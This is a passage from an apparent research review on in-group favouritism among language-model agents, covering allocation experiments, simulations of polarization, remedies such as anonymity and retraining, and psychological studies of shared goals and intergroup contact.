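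Chen attributes the tiny costless history effects to a ceiling: models already send nearly everything to the in-group based on the label alone, so history can add little. The larger models' figures fit this explanation. Terra's two costless effects, 9.57 and 0.43, add up to 10, and so do GPT-5.4's. But GPT-4.1 mini's add up to only 6.65, which left plenty of room for a larger history effect, so the ceiling doesn't explain why that effect was so small.

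The costly history effect needs a correction too, because agents with a history also give more away. In the test of prompt wording, agents without a history kept about four of their ten points. If GPT-4.1 mini gives away the other six with a gap of 1.84, about 3.9 go to its own side and 2.1 to the other. Dividing all ten points in the same proportion would widen the gap to 3.1, so extra generosity accounts for at most a third of the 3.77-point effect. The rest comes from a change in how the agent divides what it gives.

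History also affects how agents treat strangers. Chen introduced two newcomers that carried the labels but had never dealt with anyone. The effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini's treatment of them was 3.49, nearly as large as for agents it had already dealt with. Terra and the related model GPT-5.6 Luna reached their maximum favouritism after only two rounds of history.

### Histories written to order

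These results don't show whether the agents copy their group or become attached to it, since ten rounds of mutual favours could cause either. Chen therefore replaced the live rounds with scripted ones. In the polarized script each group favours itself, in the egalitarian script everyone splits evenly, and in the reversed script the agent's own group favours the other group. In a fourth script, the group label conflicts with the agent's own experience. Each group still favours itself, but the particular in-group candidate has been stingy to the agent every time, while the out-group candidate has been generous.

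The agents then made costly allocations with the labels hidden, although their logs still recorded who belonged to which group. A negative number means that the agent favoured the outsider:

| Model | Polarized | Egalitarian | Reversed | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.06 | 0.20 | −0.83 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
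| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| o3 | 7.05 | 0.04 | −7.17 | −7.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

The results in the reversed column are the hardest to reconcile with group identity. All 18 models favoured the out-group after watching their own group do so, but an agent that valued being a Blue for its own sake should at least hesitate before giving nearly everything to the Golds. These results also address the worry that the models are reciting Tajfel's experiments from their training text, because nothing in those experiments would lead a model to favour the other side.

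GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are less even-handed than they appeared in the live societies. Astra split its points 5 to 5 in 590 of 592 replies there, but it also opened every game that way, so the history it then saw was even. When Chen showed it a polarized history, it favoured its own group by 5.61 points. Other agents' conduct produced nearly all of this effect (4.96 points), while Astra's own past conduct had little effect (0.23 points when the log contained nothing else). Sonnet behaved in much the same way.

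Claude Opus 5.5 copied its group's generosity to outsiders and repaid a generous outsider, but it barely copied favouritism towards its own side. A model can therefore have a built-in reluctance to favour its own side, which may be the most useful trait in the set for anyone who wants to avoid factions. But Chen tested Opus on only a few societies per condition, and no other model behaved like it.

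### Names, labels and personal records

Hiding the labels at the moment of decision did not remove the favouritism, because the agents still saw the handles and their logs listed each handle's group. When Chen hid the labels and also gave the same candidates new handles, so that an agent could no longer find them in its log, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 to 0.11 on Haiku. When the labels were visible, new handles made almost no difference on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. To show favouritism, an agent has to connect the candidate with what it has seen, and it can do so through either the handle or the label.

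Those two cues conflict in the last column of the table. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models followed the individual's record and favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest followed the group. Showing labels made middling models give more weight to the group. GPT-4.1 favoured the generous outsider by 1.62 points with labels hidden, but favoured the stingy insider by about half a point with labels shown. So on the strongest models, an agent's good conduct can outweigh its group's bad reputation, at least when the agent deciding has experienced that conduct itself.

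### How far imitation explains it

Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do. This describes the scripted histories well, but three things complicate the conclusion.

An agent in a polarized society has seen its group favour itself, but it has also received more points from that group, so it may be repaying fellow members or expecting them to be generous again. Yamagishi raised the same doubt about Tajfel's participants. The models that rewarded a generous outsider against their own group's habits were repaying a favour, since copying the group would have led them to do the opposite. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the result as pure copying, although repayment and imitation have similar practical implications, because both respond to how agents behave and neither requires attachment to a group.

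The label effect also persists when giving is costly, at 1.84 points on GPT-4.1 mini and 4.36 on GPT-5.4. These agents had no history to imitate, so this smaller bias must come from the model itself, most likely from its training text. Chen reports no evidence of a fixed disposition to favour the in-group, which seems right for the history effect but slightly too strong for the bias as a whole.

Rewording the prompt can also weaken or remove the history effect in some models. Chen tried four versions: the original, one in plain prose, a compressed one, and one with "team" in place of "group". The plain-prose version reduced the effect from 3.77 to −0.10 on GPT-4.1 mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 on GPT-4o, so the worked example above depends on a particular phrasing. Nine stronger models kept a history effect of more than 2 points under every version, and the claim that history drives favouritism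 is safe only for them.

Chen also used the imitation account to predict how agents would react to new situations, with mixed success. In one, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the others went along. Terra's favouritism towards its group later stood at 2.3 if nothing else happened, 6.1 if the culprits apologised, 6.9 if they returned the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. A reprimand shows what the group stands for, so imitation predicts that it should work best. But a person who identified with the group would probably also be most reassured when the group took their side, so this tells us little about which account is right. (The reprimand is also no remedy for bias, since it restored the agent's partiality.)

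Another prediction was that a group member who shared a prize with the group would set an example of generosity, but the gift changed only how agents treated that member. Chen suggests that agents infer a norm from repeated behaviour rather than from one act. This is plausible, but Chen proposed it after the result was known.

The most informative of these experiments moved agents to a new group, then had them divide points between two strangers, one with the old label and one with the new. Of the 15 OpenAI models, 14 favoured the new label, Terra by 9.8 points. Yet Terra and two other models mostly still said that they belonged with their old group, so what agents said about belonging did not reliably predict how they divided points. The agents seem to have picked up a rule that agents here favour whoever shares their label, and they applied it to whichever label they currently had. In a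 test of a shared goal, agents could likewise say that they are all one team and still divide points exactly as before.

### How a slight bias divides a population

In a live society, agents' actions become the history that other agents see. A small label effect in the first round leaves a log in which each group slightly favours itself, and agents that copy the log will favour their own side more in the next round. Chen measured the components of this loop but didn't model it. Caticha and colleagues modelled a similar loop, with opinions and trust in place of points.

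In the simulation, a number, *h*, measures how much an agent agrees with a message, and is positive when it agrees. A prejudiced agent adds a fixed amount, *b*, to *h* when the message comes from its own group and subtracts *b* when it comes from an outsider, whatever the message is about.

Suppose *b* is 0.5 and the receiver mildly agrees with a message (*h* = 0.3). The adjusted agreement is 0.8 if a fellow member sent the message and −0.2 if an outsider did. In the second case, the receiver reacts as though the outsider had disagreed.

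Agreement builds trust and disagreement erodes it, so when the receiver misreads the outsider's agreement as disagreement, it trusts the outsider less. An agent also moves towards the opinions of those it trusts and away from the opinions of those it distrusts. Once the receiver's trust in the outsider turns negative, the receiver starts to adopt opposite views, and their disagreement becomes real.

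If prejudice is fairly common in the population, the groups end up distrusting each other and holding opposed opinions. If only some agents are prejudiced, but strongly, trust can follow the labels while opinions do not, because the unprejudiced agents maintain a split of their own. This second state is very durable. When Caticha and colleagues extended twelve runs from 500 interactions per pair to a million, the correlation between opinion and label rose only from 0.033 to 0.034. Reversing the prejudice doesn't bring harmony either, because agents that favour outsiders come to distrust their own group, and the population settles into a state with no consistent camps.

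How much of this carries over to language models is uncertain. Caticha and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.6 Luna follows the rule for changing opinions, and its opinions moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 tests. But they tested only one model, answering one question at a time, and the divided populations exist only in the simulation.

If the model is roughly right, testing agents one at a time can measure *b* but not show how it will affect the population. The timing of a remedy would also matter. Hiding the labels from the start sets *b* to zero, and two camps still form, but they are unrelated to the labels. Hiding the labels after the camps have formed should do less, because by then each agent distrusts particular individuals. Chen found much the same with the handles.

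### An even-handed example, or no labels at all

The most direct remedy for a bias that agents pick up from each other is to give them better behaviour to copy. After Chen's egalitarian script, no model favoured its group by more than 1.6 points. Terra's favouritism was 0.24, compared with 8.96 after the polarized script. A developer could try this by starting a population with agents that divide things evenly, as Astra did on its own.

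This seems to prevent favouritism rather than remove it. The agents had seen only even splits, so nobody knows whether ten even rounds would undo ten biased ones. The agents also couldn't see the labels when they decided, so the test doesn't show how much favouritism a visible label would bring back. An agent that learns fairness by copying can also unlearn it by copying. Terra needed only two rounds of live history to reach full favouritism, so a few biased agents might quickly undo the effect of a good example.

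Hiding the labels works better the earlier it happens. Lee's agents showed no bias when they never saw a label. For agents that already have a history, the labels have to be removed and the familiar names replaced with aliases. Doing both removed nearly all the favouritism Chen measured. But an agent that can't recognise others also can't reward them for good conduct. Terra gave nearly nine points more to an outsider who had treated it well than to an insider who hadn't, and aliases would remove that difference along with the bias. In many real systems, agents also need to know who is responsible for what.

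### Reasoning and instructions

Reasoning step by step is a remedy that leaves the labels in place. In Soffer and colleagues' conformity test, it removed most of the influence of arbitrary colours. The picture is similar when the average also takes in their two other kinds of group, AI against human and the model's own family against GPT models. The share of trials on which the model adopted its peers' wrong answer was:

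| Who gave the wrong answer | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Peers with no group label | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

Reasoning shrank the gap between the groups from 9.1 to 2.5 percentage points. The remaining group effects were no longer statistically significant on average, but were still significant for the colours.

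The scoring covered only questions that the model could answer correctly by itself, so reasoning gave it an answer to weigh against the crowd's. Reasoning doesn't seem to help when the task is to divide points between two strangers, which has no right answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini both reason before they reply, yet their history effects in Chen's costly task were 7.21 and 5.68 points, among the larger ones. If an agent has just watched everyone favour their own side, reasoning carefully about that evidence may well lead it to do the same.

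Reasoning has other drawbacks. Soffer and colleagues cite work in which it made models less willing to accept a consensus, even a correct one. It also costs money, and an operator who cuts it to save on computing brings the bias back, perhaps without realising. Soffer and colleagues recommend having each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. This keeps group labels out of the first judgement, whatever the model, although they can still affect later revisions.

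One can also tell an agent to ignore who is speaking. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a persona, such as a software engineer who values evidence, and showed it answers from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar one. When both peers were wrong, GPT-4o adopted the similar peer's answer more often. On a set of hard exam questions, this gap grew from 4.3 to 20.8 percentage points as the difference between the peers widened. With the most different pairs, GPT-4o got 87.0% of questions right when the similar peer had the correct answer and 58.0% when the dissimilar peer did.

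Lei and colleagues then compared three remedies. The first was a short instruction to judge each answer "based solely on its factual correctness". The second made the agent argue against both peers' answers and then for both before deciding. The third had it imagine the comments of a neutral logician and a sceptic. All three reduced the bias. Surprisingly, the short instruction reduced it most, even though it takes much less computation.

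There are reasons not to rely too heavily on instructing agents to disregard identity. Lei and colleagues tested the remedies on one model and one set of questions. Their groups also weren't arbitrary. A software engineer might sensibly trust a data scientist over an artist on a technical question, so some of what the instruction removed may have been a reasonable guess about expertise. No one has shown that an agent would obey such an instruction after watching its peers do the opposite for ten rounds. Concealing the peers' personas leaves the agent no identity to disregard, and it brought the bias closest to zero.

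### Debate without names

The most careful test of concealing identity used debates in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and then revise their own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed the markers that showed an agent which answer was its own. This concerns bias between an agent and its peers, not between groups, but it shows what anonymity can do when agents judge arguments.

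They measured two things in cases where an agent and its peer had disagreed. Conformity is how often the agent switches to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is how often it repeats its own. In their model, an agent holds a certain weight of belief in each answer. It adds some weight to its own previous answer and some to the peer's, then picks an answer with a probability proportional to the totals. The gap between the two measures is then

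conformity − obstinacy = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own) + (weight added for peer − weight added for self)] ÷ total belief

The first bracket is an honest difference of opinion, and the second is identity bias because it depends only on who gave the answer. Suppose an agent has belief 3 in its own answer and 1 in its peer's. If it adds 1 for itself and 5 for the peer, the totals are 4 and 6, and it will switch 60% of the time even though it initially favored its own answer three to one. If it adds 1 for each, the totals are 4 and 2, and it will switch only a third of the time. An agent that can't tell who gave which answer has to add the same weight to both.

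Removing identity markers sometimes had a large effect. With the markers, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters answering medical questions switched to its peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time, a gap of 60.8 percentage points. Without them, the gap was 2.4 points. The model also abandoned correct answers for wrong ones 64.3% less often, while its useful corrections fell by only 14.9%.

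In other cases, much of the bias remained after anonymization. Choi and colleagues' theory predicts a gap of zero between identical agents once the markers are gone. Mistral's preference for its own answers on school mathematics only halved, from −0.302 to −0.157. Llama, which had favoured its peer's answers on the medical questions by 0.151, came to favour its own (−0.157), so something besides the markers was evidently affecting its choices.

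In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test, the bias made agents defer too much to the peer, whereas agents in the group experiments discounted outsiders. Anonymity addresses both problems because it removes the information each depends on. It should work less well where agents can recognise each other by what they write, or where they meet repeatedly and need to remember who was reliable.

### Retraining the model

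All of these remedies change the agent's surroundings, not the model. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, tried to change the model. They collected 3,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" and had GPT-4.1 write a biased moral judgement and a neutral one about each. They trained three small, older models on the neutral judgements and also used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred of two responses and less likely to produce the rejected one.

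GPT-4.1 scored the models' sentences for bias from 0 to 100. After retraining, the in-group score of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters fell from 64.1 to 22.6, and its out-group score fell from 75.4 to 18.4. The other two models ended up between 20 and 28 on both. Putting up to three examples in the prompt, a simpler alternative to retraining, lowered Llama's scores by little more than a fifth. The difference in tone between "We" and "They" sentences shrank from 0.47 to 0.05 on a nine-point happiness scale, although the 0.47 seems to come from a newer set of models than the retrained ones.

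GPT-4.1 both supplied the training data and judged the results, so the models may partly have learned to write what GPT-4.1 rates as neutral. A more important limitation is that Prama and colleagues measured only the sentences the models wrote. Nobody has checked whether a model retrained this way divides points more evenly or listens more to outsiders. Retraining could plausibly reduce the label effect, since that effect comes from training text.

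Retraining may not remove the history effect, because the agent picks it up from its log after training. The closest test of this is GPT-6 Astra, which already shows no label effect, the result retraining aims for. It still favoured its own group by about 5 points after reading that other agents had favoured theirs. If all agents were like this, a history of favouritism might never arise. In a mixed population, other agents could create one, and the retrained agents would probably copy it.

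## How a shared goal reduces bias between groups of people

A shared goal acts on the relation between groups, whereas hiding labels, setting a good example and retraining act on an individual agent or on what it sees. The joint tasks at Robbers Cave could have reduced conflict through mutual need, a common identity or friendly contact. Which of these was responsible matters much more when a goal stays out of reach than when such tasks succeed, because groups can stop needing each other in practice while friendships between their members remain.

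### Needing each other

Sherif thought that groups' feelings about each other depend on how each can help or harm the other. In a contest, whatever helps one side hurts the other. Dovidio, Gaertner and Kawakami explain in *Intergroup Contact* (2003) that each side then correctly sees the other as trying to frustrate it, and becomes hostile. By the same reasoning, groups develop goodwill when neither can get what it wants alone.

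The psychologist Morton Deutsch had worked out a more general version in 1949. People are positively interdependent when each can reach a goal only if the others reach theirs, and negatively interdependent when one person's success rules out another's. Deutsch expected positively interdependent people to be content to let someone else do a job for them, to like those whose actions helped, and to be more open to influence. These effects don't require anyone to feel part of a larger group.

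The best evidence for this account comes from cricket leagues in India. Lowe (2021), in *Types of Contact*, organised the leagues and randomly assigned men from different castes their teammates and opponents. Some players therefore met other castes mainly as teammates, and others met them mainly as opponents. Playing on the same team increased friendships between castes, made trade between them more efficient and reduced favouritism towards players' own caste. Playing against other castes generally reduced interaction with them. Both groups met other castes through the same sport, so the difference must come from being on the same side.

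Being on the same side involves more than needing each other, though, because teammates also share an identity. Lowe's experiment had one more feature that bears on this. Some teams received pay for the team's performance and others for each player's own. Team pay ties the players' fortunes together more tightly, so it should have made them friendlier if dependence was doing the work. It made little difference. (This is only a test at the margin, since a player on individual pay still needed the others to win a match.)

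A factory in West Bengal provides a better test. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025), a review of field experiments, describes how the economist Arkadev Ghosh assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu teams or to mixed teams with Muslims. Some teams had assembly-line jobs that required constant coordination, while others had jobs that people could do mostly independently. Mixing improved Hindus' attitudes only in the jobs that required coordination, which were also the only jobs where it lowered productivity. The mixed teams in those jobs were slower but did not fail. Still, the result counts against the idea that cooperation has to go smoothly to reduce bias.

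The main problem for the interdependence account is that bias often doesn't depend on the groups' interests. Tajfel found bias between groups that weren't competing, and cooperation doesn't reliably remove it. *Reducing Intergroup Bias* (Gaertner, Mann and colleagues, 1989) lists several experiments in which cooperating groups were as biased as competing ones. It also describes an experiment in which two groups worked together in laboratory coats. Bias was higher when each group had its own colour than when all the coats matched, even though the goal was the same in both cases.

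### Becoming one group

Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio's common in-group identity model starts from the claim that dividing people into groups mostly brings members of the same group closer, and does less to push outsiders away. If people come to see both groups as one, they should therefore extend the warmth they feel for fellow members to the former outsiders. A shared goal is one way to bring about this change, and other ways might work as well.

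Bias is the difference between how people rate their own group and how they rate outsiders, so it shrinks if they come to like outsiders more or their own group less. On this account, a common identity should reduce bias by making people like outsiders more. Persuading people that they are just separate individuals should reduce it by making them like their own group less, because it removes the bond that made insiders special.

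Gaertner and colleagues tested this on 360 students in 60 sessions of six. Each session began with two groups of three in separate rooms. The students imagined that their plane had crashed in the Minnesota woods in January, gave their group a name, and agreed on a ranking of ten salvaged items by their value for survival. Then the two groups met in one of three ways:

- In the one-group condition, members of the two groups sat in alternate seats round one table, chose a joint name and agreed on a single ranking. To qualify for a $10 lottery, they had to beat another group of six that was supposedly meeting elsewhere on campus.
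- In the two-groups condition, each group sat together, kept its name and explained its ranking to the other. The two groups competed with each other to qualify.
- In the separate-individuals condition, students sat at their own tables with their backs to the centre of the room, used personal nicknames and presented their own rankings. Each competed with the other five.

Most students saw the meeting as intended, with 72%, 80% and 68% choosing the matching description. They then rated each other from 1 to 7 on how likeable, honest, cooperative and valuable to the discussion each one was, and said whom they would elect as leader in a real crash.

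| | One group | Two groups | Separate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of original group | 5.71 | 5.80 | 5.39 |
| Average rating of the other group | 5.54 | 5.31 | 5.12 |
| Bias | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Leader votes for original group, leaving out votes for oneself | 37% | 53% | 54% |

Bias was 0.32 lower in the one-group condition than in the two-groups condition. Higher ratings of outsiders account for 0.23 of that difference, and lower ratings of insiders account for the other 0.09, though the change in insider ratings was too small to be statistically reliable. On likeability alone, outsiders scored 5.31 in the one-group condition and 4.90 in the two-groups condition, while insiders scored nearly the same in both (5.56 and 5.59).

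The separate individuals also showed less bias, but they rated everyone lower than the two-groups students did, insiders by 0.41 and outsiders by 0.19. Judged only by the gap between insider and outsider ratings, both treatments succeeded, but the separate individuals ended up liking each other less, while the one-group students liked each other about as much as before or more. The two treatments also differed in the leader votes. A student who doesn't vote for himself has two insiders and three outsiders to choose from, so an even-handed vote would go to insiders 40% of the time. Only the one-group students voted for insiders at close to that rate.

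### What the experiment mixed together

The one-group students saw themselves as one group, but they also cooperated and talked freely, and the experimenters told them before they rated anyone that they had beaten the other six. The students in the other conditions heard their results only at the end. So the experiment doesn't separate the effects of a common identity from those of interdependence or the pleasure of winning.

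Gaertner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that if winning had made the students feel generous, their ratings of insiders should have risen too, and they didn't. This reply is reasonable but not decisive, because the comparison students were competing alongside their own group, which could have raised their ratings of insiders by about as much as winning did. For the same reason, some of the 0.32 may reflect harm from competition rather than benefit from a common identity. The study had no condition in which two groups met with nothing at stake.

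Correlations within the one-group condition give the model some further support. Students who felt more strongly that the six were one group tended to rate the outsiders higher (*r* = 0.25), but this feeling had no reliable link to ratings of insiders. The correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ratings of outsiders, and liking the outsiders may have made students feel more like one group, rather than the reverse.

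Two related experiments by the same researchers give better evidence because they hold the goal constant. In one, both groups always cooperated on the survival problem and only the seating varied. Students whose seats alternated between the groups felt more like one group and voted less along group lines, although the difference in liking was only a tendency. In the other, students sat face to face without working together and had no shared or opposing goal, but cues that they were one group still reduced bias. If seating can produce part of a shared goal's effect, that part can't depend on reaching the goal.

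*How Does Cooperation Reduce Intergroup Bias?* (Gaertner, Mann and colleagues, 1990) generalized this into the hypothesis that cooperation reduces bias by leading members of two groups to see themselves as one group. The most relevant later experiment, reported in *Reducing intergroup bias* (Gaertner and colleagues, 1999), was designed to separate two elements of cooperation, interaction (the groups worked with each other) and common fate (they would win or lose together).

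Interaction reduced bias in the ratings. When the groups were interacting, common fate was also linked to less bias, but only in the students' facial expressions as they listened to each other. Dovidio and colleagues cite this experiment for their conclusion that common goals without cooperative interaction may matter less than Allport thought. This suggests that just announcing a goal may not be enough to calm rival groups.

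The experiment also changed the model. Members' perception of two subgroups within one larger group, rather than one undivided group, best explained the drop in bias.

Common identity has produced less consistent results outside these laboratories. *Does a Common Ingroup Identity Reduce Weight Bias?* (Brochu, Banfield and Dovidio, 2020) found that a common identity reduced prejudice against fat people only when participants were reminded that fat people face discrimination. A 2024 review, *The Psychological Effects and Influencing Factors Of Common Ingroup Identity*, concludes that the effects can be positive or negative depending on conditions, and calls for retesting the contradictory results.

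### Getting to know each other

The third explanation is Gordon Allport's contact hypothesis of 1954, that people become less prejudiced against another group when they meet its members under good conditions. Allport named four conditions: equal status, cooperation between the groups, common goals, and the support of authorities or custom. The theories overlap, since Allport also wrote that contact reduces prejudice more if people "regard themselves as part of a team."

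Dovidio and colleagues mention an early study of the American merchant marine, from the Second World War, in which White seamen had more positive racial attitudes the more voyages they had made with Black seamen. A few years later, Deutsch and Mary Evans Collins compared an integrated housing project with a segregated one. White residents of the integrated project had more contact with their Black neighbours and were less prejudiced. Neighbours have no particular goal to reach together, so if contact explains this result, a shared goal may help mainly by giving people a reason to spend time together.

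*A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies and made the case for contact look overwhelming. Contact typically reduced prejudice, usually toward the whole out-group and not just the people met. Allport's conditions helped but weren't necessary. Lowe's review puts the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of tolerant answers to a yes-or-no question from 50% to about 71%.

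Most of those studies were not experiments, so their results may only show that friendly people seek out more contact. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, a 2019 review by Paluck, Green and Green, kept only randomised experiments that measured outcomes at least a day after the contact began, and only 27 qualified. Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2020) reviewed 418 experiments on reducing prejudice by any method. Lowe notes that the smaller ones tended to find stronger effects, as one would expect if researchers don't publish disappointing results.

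Registration can avoid this problem, because researchers who publish their plans beforehand can't quietly drop the measures that showed no effect. Lowe analysed only registered experiments. *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026) also included unregistered ones but left out online contact.

| Review | Studies | Average effect (standard deviations) | Registered studies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515, mostly not randomised | 0.43 | – |
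| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 experiments | 0.39 | 0.02 (three studies) |
| Lowe | 41 experiments | 0.08 for contact alone, 0.13 as part of a package | the same |
| Clochard | 61 experiments | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Clochard's average effect falls to 0.24 after one correction for publication bias and to 0.17 after a deliberately conservative correction for selective reporting. The safest estimate for a new programme seems to be about 0.1 or 0.15. That effect is real but small. For comparison, an effect of 0.08 would move the evenly split question from 50% to 54%. Lowe expects about three in four future programmes to have a positive effect.

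### Friends without wider tolerance

Some effects on the people who met were much larger than these averages. Salma Mousa assigned Iraqi Christian footballers to all-Christian teams or to teams that included Muslims. Six months after the programme, those from mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims. But Lowe reports no detectable effect on whether they attended a mixed social event, visited a restaurant in Mosul or donated to a mixed charity. In the cricket leagues, too, the strongest effect was on whom players chose for a future team.

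In experiments that measured both, behaviour and attitudes towards the whole out-group improved by 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations less than those towards the out-group members people had met. Only about six experiments of each type allow this comparison, and Clochard finds a narrower gap. Even so, Pettigrew and Tropp's claim that the benefits typically spread to the whole out-group now looks too optimistic. This limit is serious in a large population, because most members of one group will never work with most members of the other.

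Meeting more of Allport's conditions doesn't seem to strengthen the effect. In-person programmes that met all four did no better than the rest, and the long ones among them had an average effect of only 0.05. Norwegian recruits shared rooms for eight weeks of boot camp, with equal rank, common tasks and officers who enforced cooperation. Living with ethnic minorities improved recruits' opinion of immigrants' work ethic, but didn't change their view of whether immigrants make Norway a better place to live.

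Clochard even finds that contact programmes work less well when they score higher for common goals. Online raters scored each programme from 0 to 100, and the scores ranged from 43 to 86. Each extra point was associated with an effect about 0.008 smaller, which adds up to a difference of roughly 0.3 across that range, as large as the average effect.

These results don't show that common goals do harm. The scores were not randomly assigned, programmes that scored high on one condition tended to score high on the others, and ratings by Clochard and by ChatGPT gave less consistent results. No programme scored near zero. Lowe's cricket experiment randomised whether people shared a goal, and sharing one helped. Both findings could hold if it matters a lot whether groups are on the same side or opposed, but matters little how closely the goals of groups on the same side match.

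Contact can also backfire under good conditions. Mousa, Naumann and Scacco (2025) studied a twelve-week support programme for Lebanese and Syrian youths. According to Lowe, those in mixed classes expressed less prejudice afterwards but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The drop came from the Lebanese, who are the dominant group. Mousa and colleagues see signs that they felt their status was threatened and had bad experiences. They also found that lessons in empathy modestly reduced prejudice without this side effect, so contact isn't the only way to reduce it.

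### When one big group is the problem

People often like their group partly because it differs from others. Joint work can blur that difference, and people may then try to restore it by treating the other group worse. In 1987 Rupert Brown and Gillian Wade had pairs of student teams produce a magazine article together. Teams with clearly separate jobs felt friendlier towards each other than teams whose contributions overlapped. All of the pairs had a shared goal, so the goal alone was not enough to produce the friendlier feelings.

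More recent work supports this. In four experiments with 1,537 people in Poland and Portugal, Guerra and colleagues (2026) studied how people react when they feel that others put their group in the wrong category. This threat increased collective narcissism, the belief that one's group is exceptional and underrated, which was linked to hostility towards outsiders. *Battling ingroup bias with effective intergroup leadership* (2021) recommends that leaders describe each subgroup by its part in a cooperative relationship, rather than promote a collective identity that absorbs the subgroups.

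Gaertner and Dovidio argue that people don't have to forget their old group to join a larger one. *Support for Social Change Among Members of Advantaged Groups* (2022) sets out four ways to picture two groups: as separate individuals, as separate groups, as one group, or as two groups within one, which psychologists call a dual identity. In 1989, Gaertner and colleagues compared a dual identity to a family, in which parents and children remain distinct without doubting that they belong together. The 1999 result, in which picturing two subgroups within a larger group explained most of the drop in bias, is direct evidence that a dual identity can reduce it.

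Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel raised a second objection to dual identity in 1999. Once two groups belong to something larger, they can judge each other by how well they represent it, and each tends to take itself as the model. Steffens, Reese and colleagues (2017), in *When does activating diversity alleviate, when does it increase intergroup bias?*, call this in-group projection. Suppose that a team of careful chemists and a team of quick programmers merge into one laboratory. The chemists may decide that good laboratory work is careful, while the programmers decide that it is quick. The common identity that was supposed to remove bias has then given each team a new reason to look down on the other.

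The usual reply is to change what people think the larger group is like. According to *The Legacy of European Social Psychology*, a history by the European Association of Social Psychology, people judge the other group more favourably when they see the larger group as diverse. They also project less if they don't think their own group is especially typical of the larger one. In the example, the director could say that the laboratory needs both care and speed. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it means that saying "we are all one team" isn't enough unless both groups' ways of doing things count in that team.

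### If the goal is announced but never met

On the interdependence account, the reduction in bias depends on each group believing that the other's help improves its chances. An announcement could create that belief immediately, and an unreachable goal could sustain it until the groups find out that they can't reach it, but each failed attempt should weaken it. Once both groups know that they will fail whatever they do, neither has a reason to value the other's help with the goal, and the goodwill that depended on that help should disappear. The Bengali factory suggests that disappointing results needn't end the goodwill, provided that people can see they still need each other.

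The common identity model gives the most reason to expect that an unreachable goal can reduce bias. If announcing the goal makes people think of themselves as one group, bias should fall before anyone has achieved anything, and it should stay low for as long as they see themselves that way. Failure threatens this shared identity indirectly, by leading people to ask whose fault it was. In-group projection predicts that each group will blame the other for not living up to what the whole group stands for.

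Contact theory predicts that announcing a shared goal won't reduce bias between groups that stay apart. If the groups do work together, an unreachable goal might reduce bias more than an easy one because they would spend more time together. But that time has to be pleasant. In *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact*, Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues find that bad encounters affect attitudes more strongly than good ones, especially when people want to avoid contact and can. Repeated frustrating failures could therefore increase bias more than friendly moments reduced it, and any friendships that survived might not extend to people outside the project.

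Cooperation may also reduce bias partly for a simpler reason, which Dovidio and colleagues mention. Success is rewarding, and people may come to like whoever was with them when they succeeded. If that accounts for most of the effect, a goal that nobody ever reaches should do very little. The 1989 experiment can't rule this out, because its one-group students had just been told that they had won. Stephen Worchel's experiments address the question much more directly, because some of their groups cooperated and failed.

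## What shared goals do in groups of AI agents

No published experiment appears to have compared rival groups of AI agents with and without a shared goal, so the evidence on whether such a goal weakens side-taking is indirect. One study gave every agent the same objective and varied the labels, another varied how much threat the agents faced, and a third varied whether teams competed. The closest comparison comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers varied how much reward the teams shared, but those teams were not already in conflict.

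### One objective, several labels

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) mixed agents from three to five families of open language models, such as Gemma and Qwen, in groups of 9, 12 or 25. No agent had a personality, a private goal or an individual reward, and each group succeeded or failed as a whole.

The agents played two games. In Leader Election, each agent votes for one agent every round, and the group succeeds if one candidate gets three-quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, an agent leaves the game when about two-thirds of those remaining vote to remove it, and the group wins once few enough agents are left. In both games, each agent sends its vote and a short message to two others every round and reads only the messages addressed to it.

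These objectives mostly fit the definition of a shared goal, because no family can reach them alone. With three families of three, a leader needs seven votes, and two whole families together have only six.

The shared goal is less clear in the prompts than in the scoring. Agents in Leader Election read that if they fail to agree, the process "simply concludes without a leader", which gives them little reason to care. Under the Exclusion prompt, "You WIN" if few enough agents remain, but it is unclear whether agents that have left also win, so an agent could easily conclude that it has to survive. Del Giudice and colleagues call the games "no-stakes", which is true of the scoring, but the agents may not have understood them that way.

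### How to measure a faction

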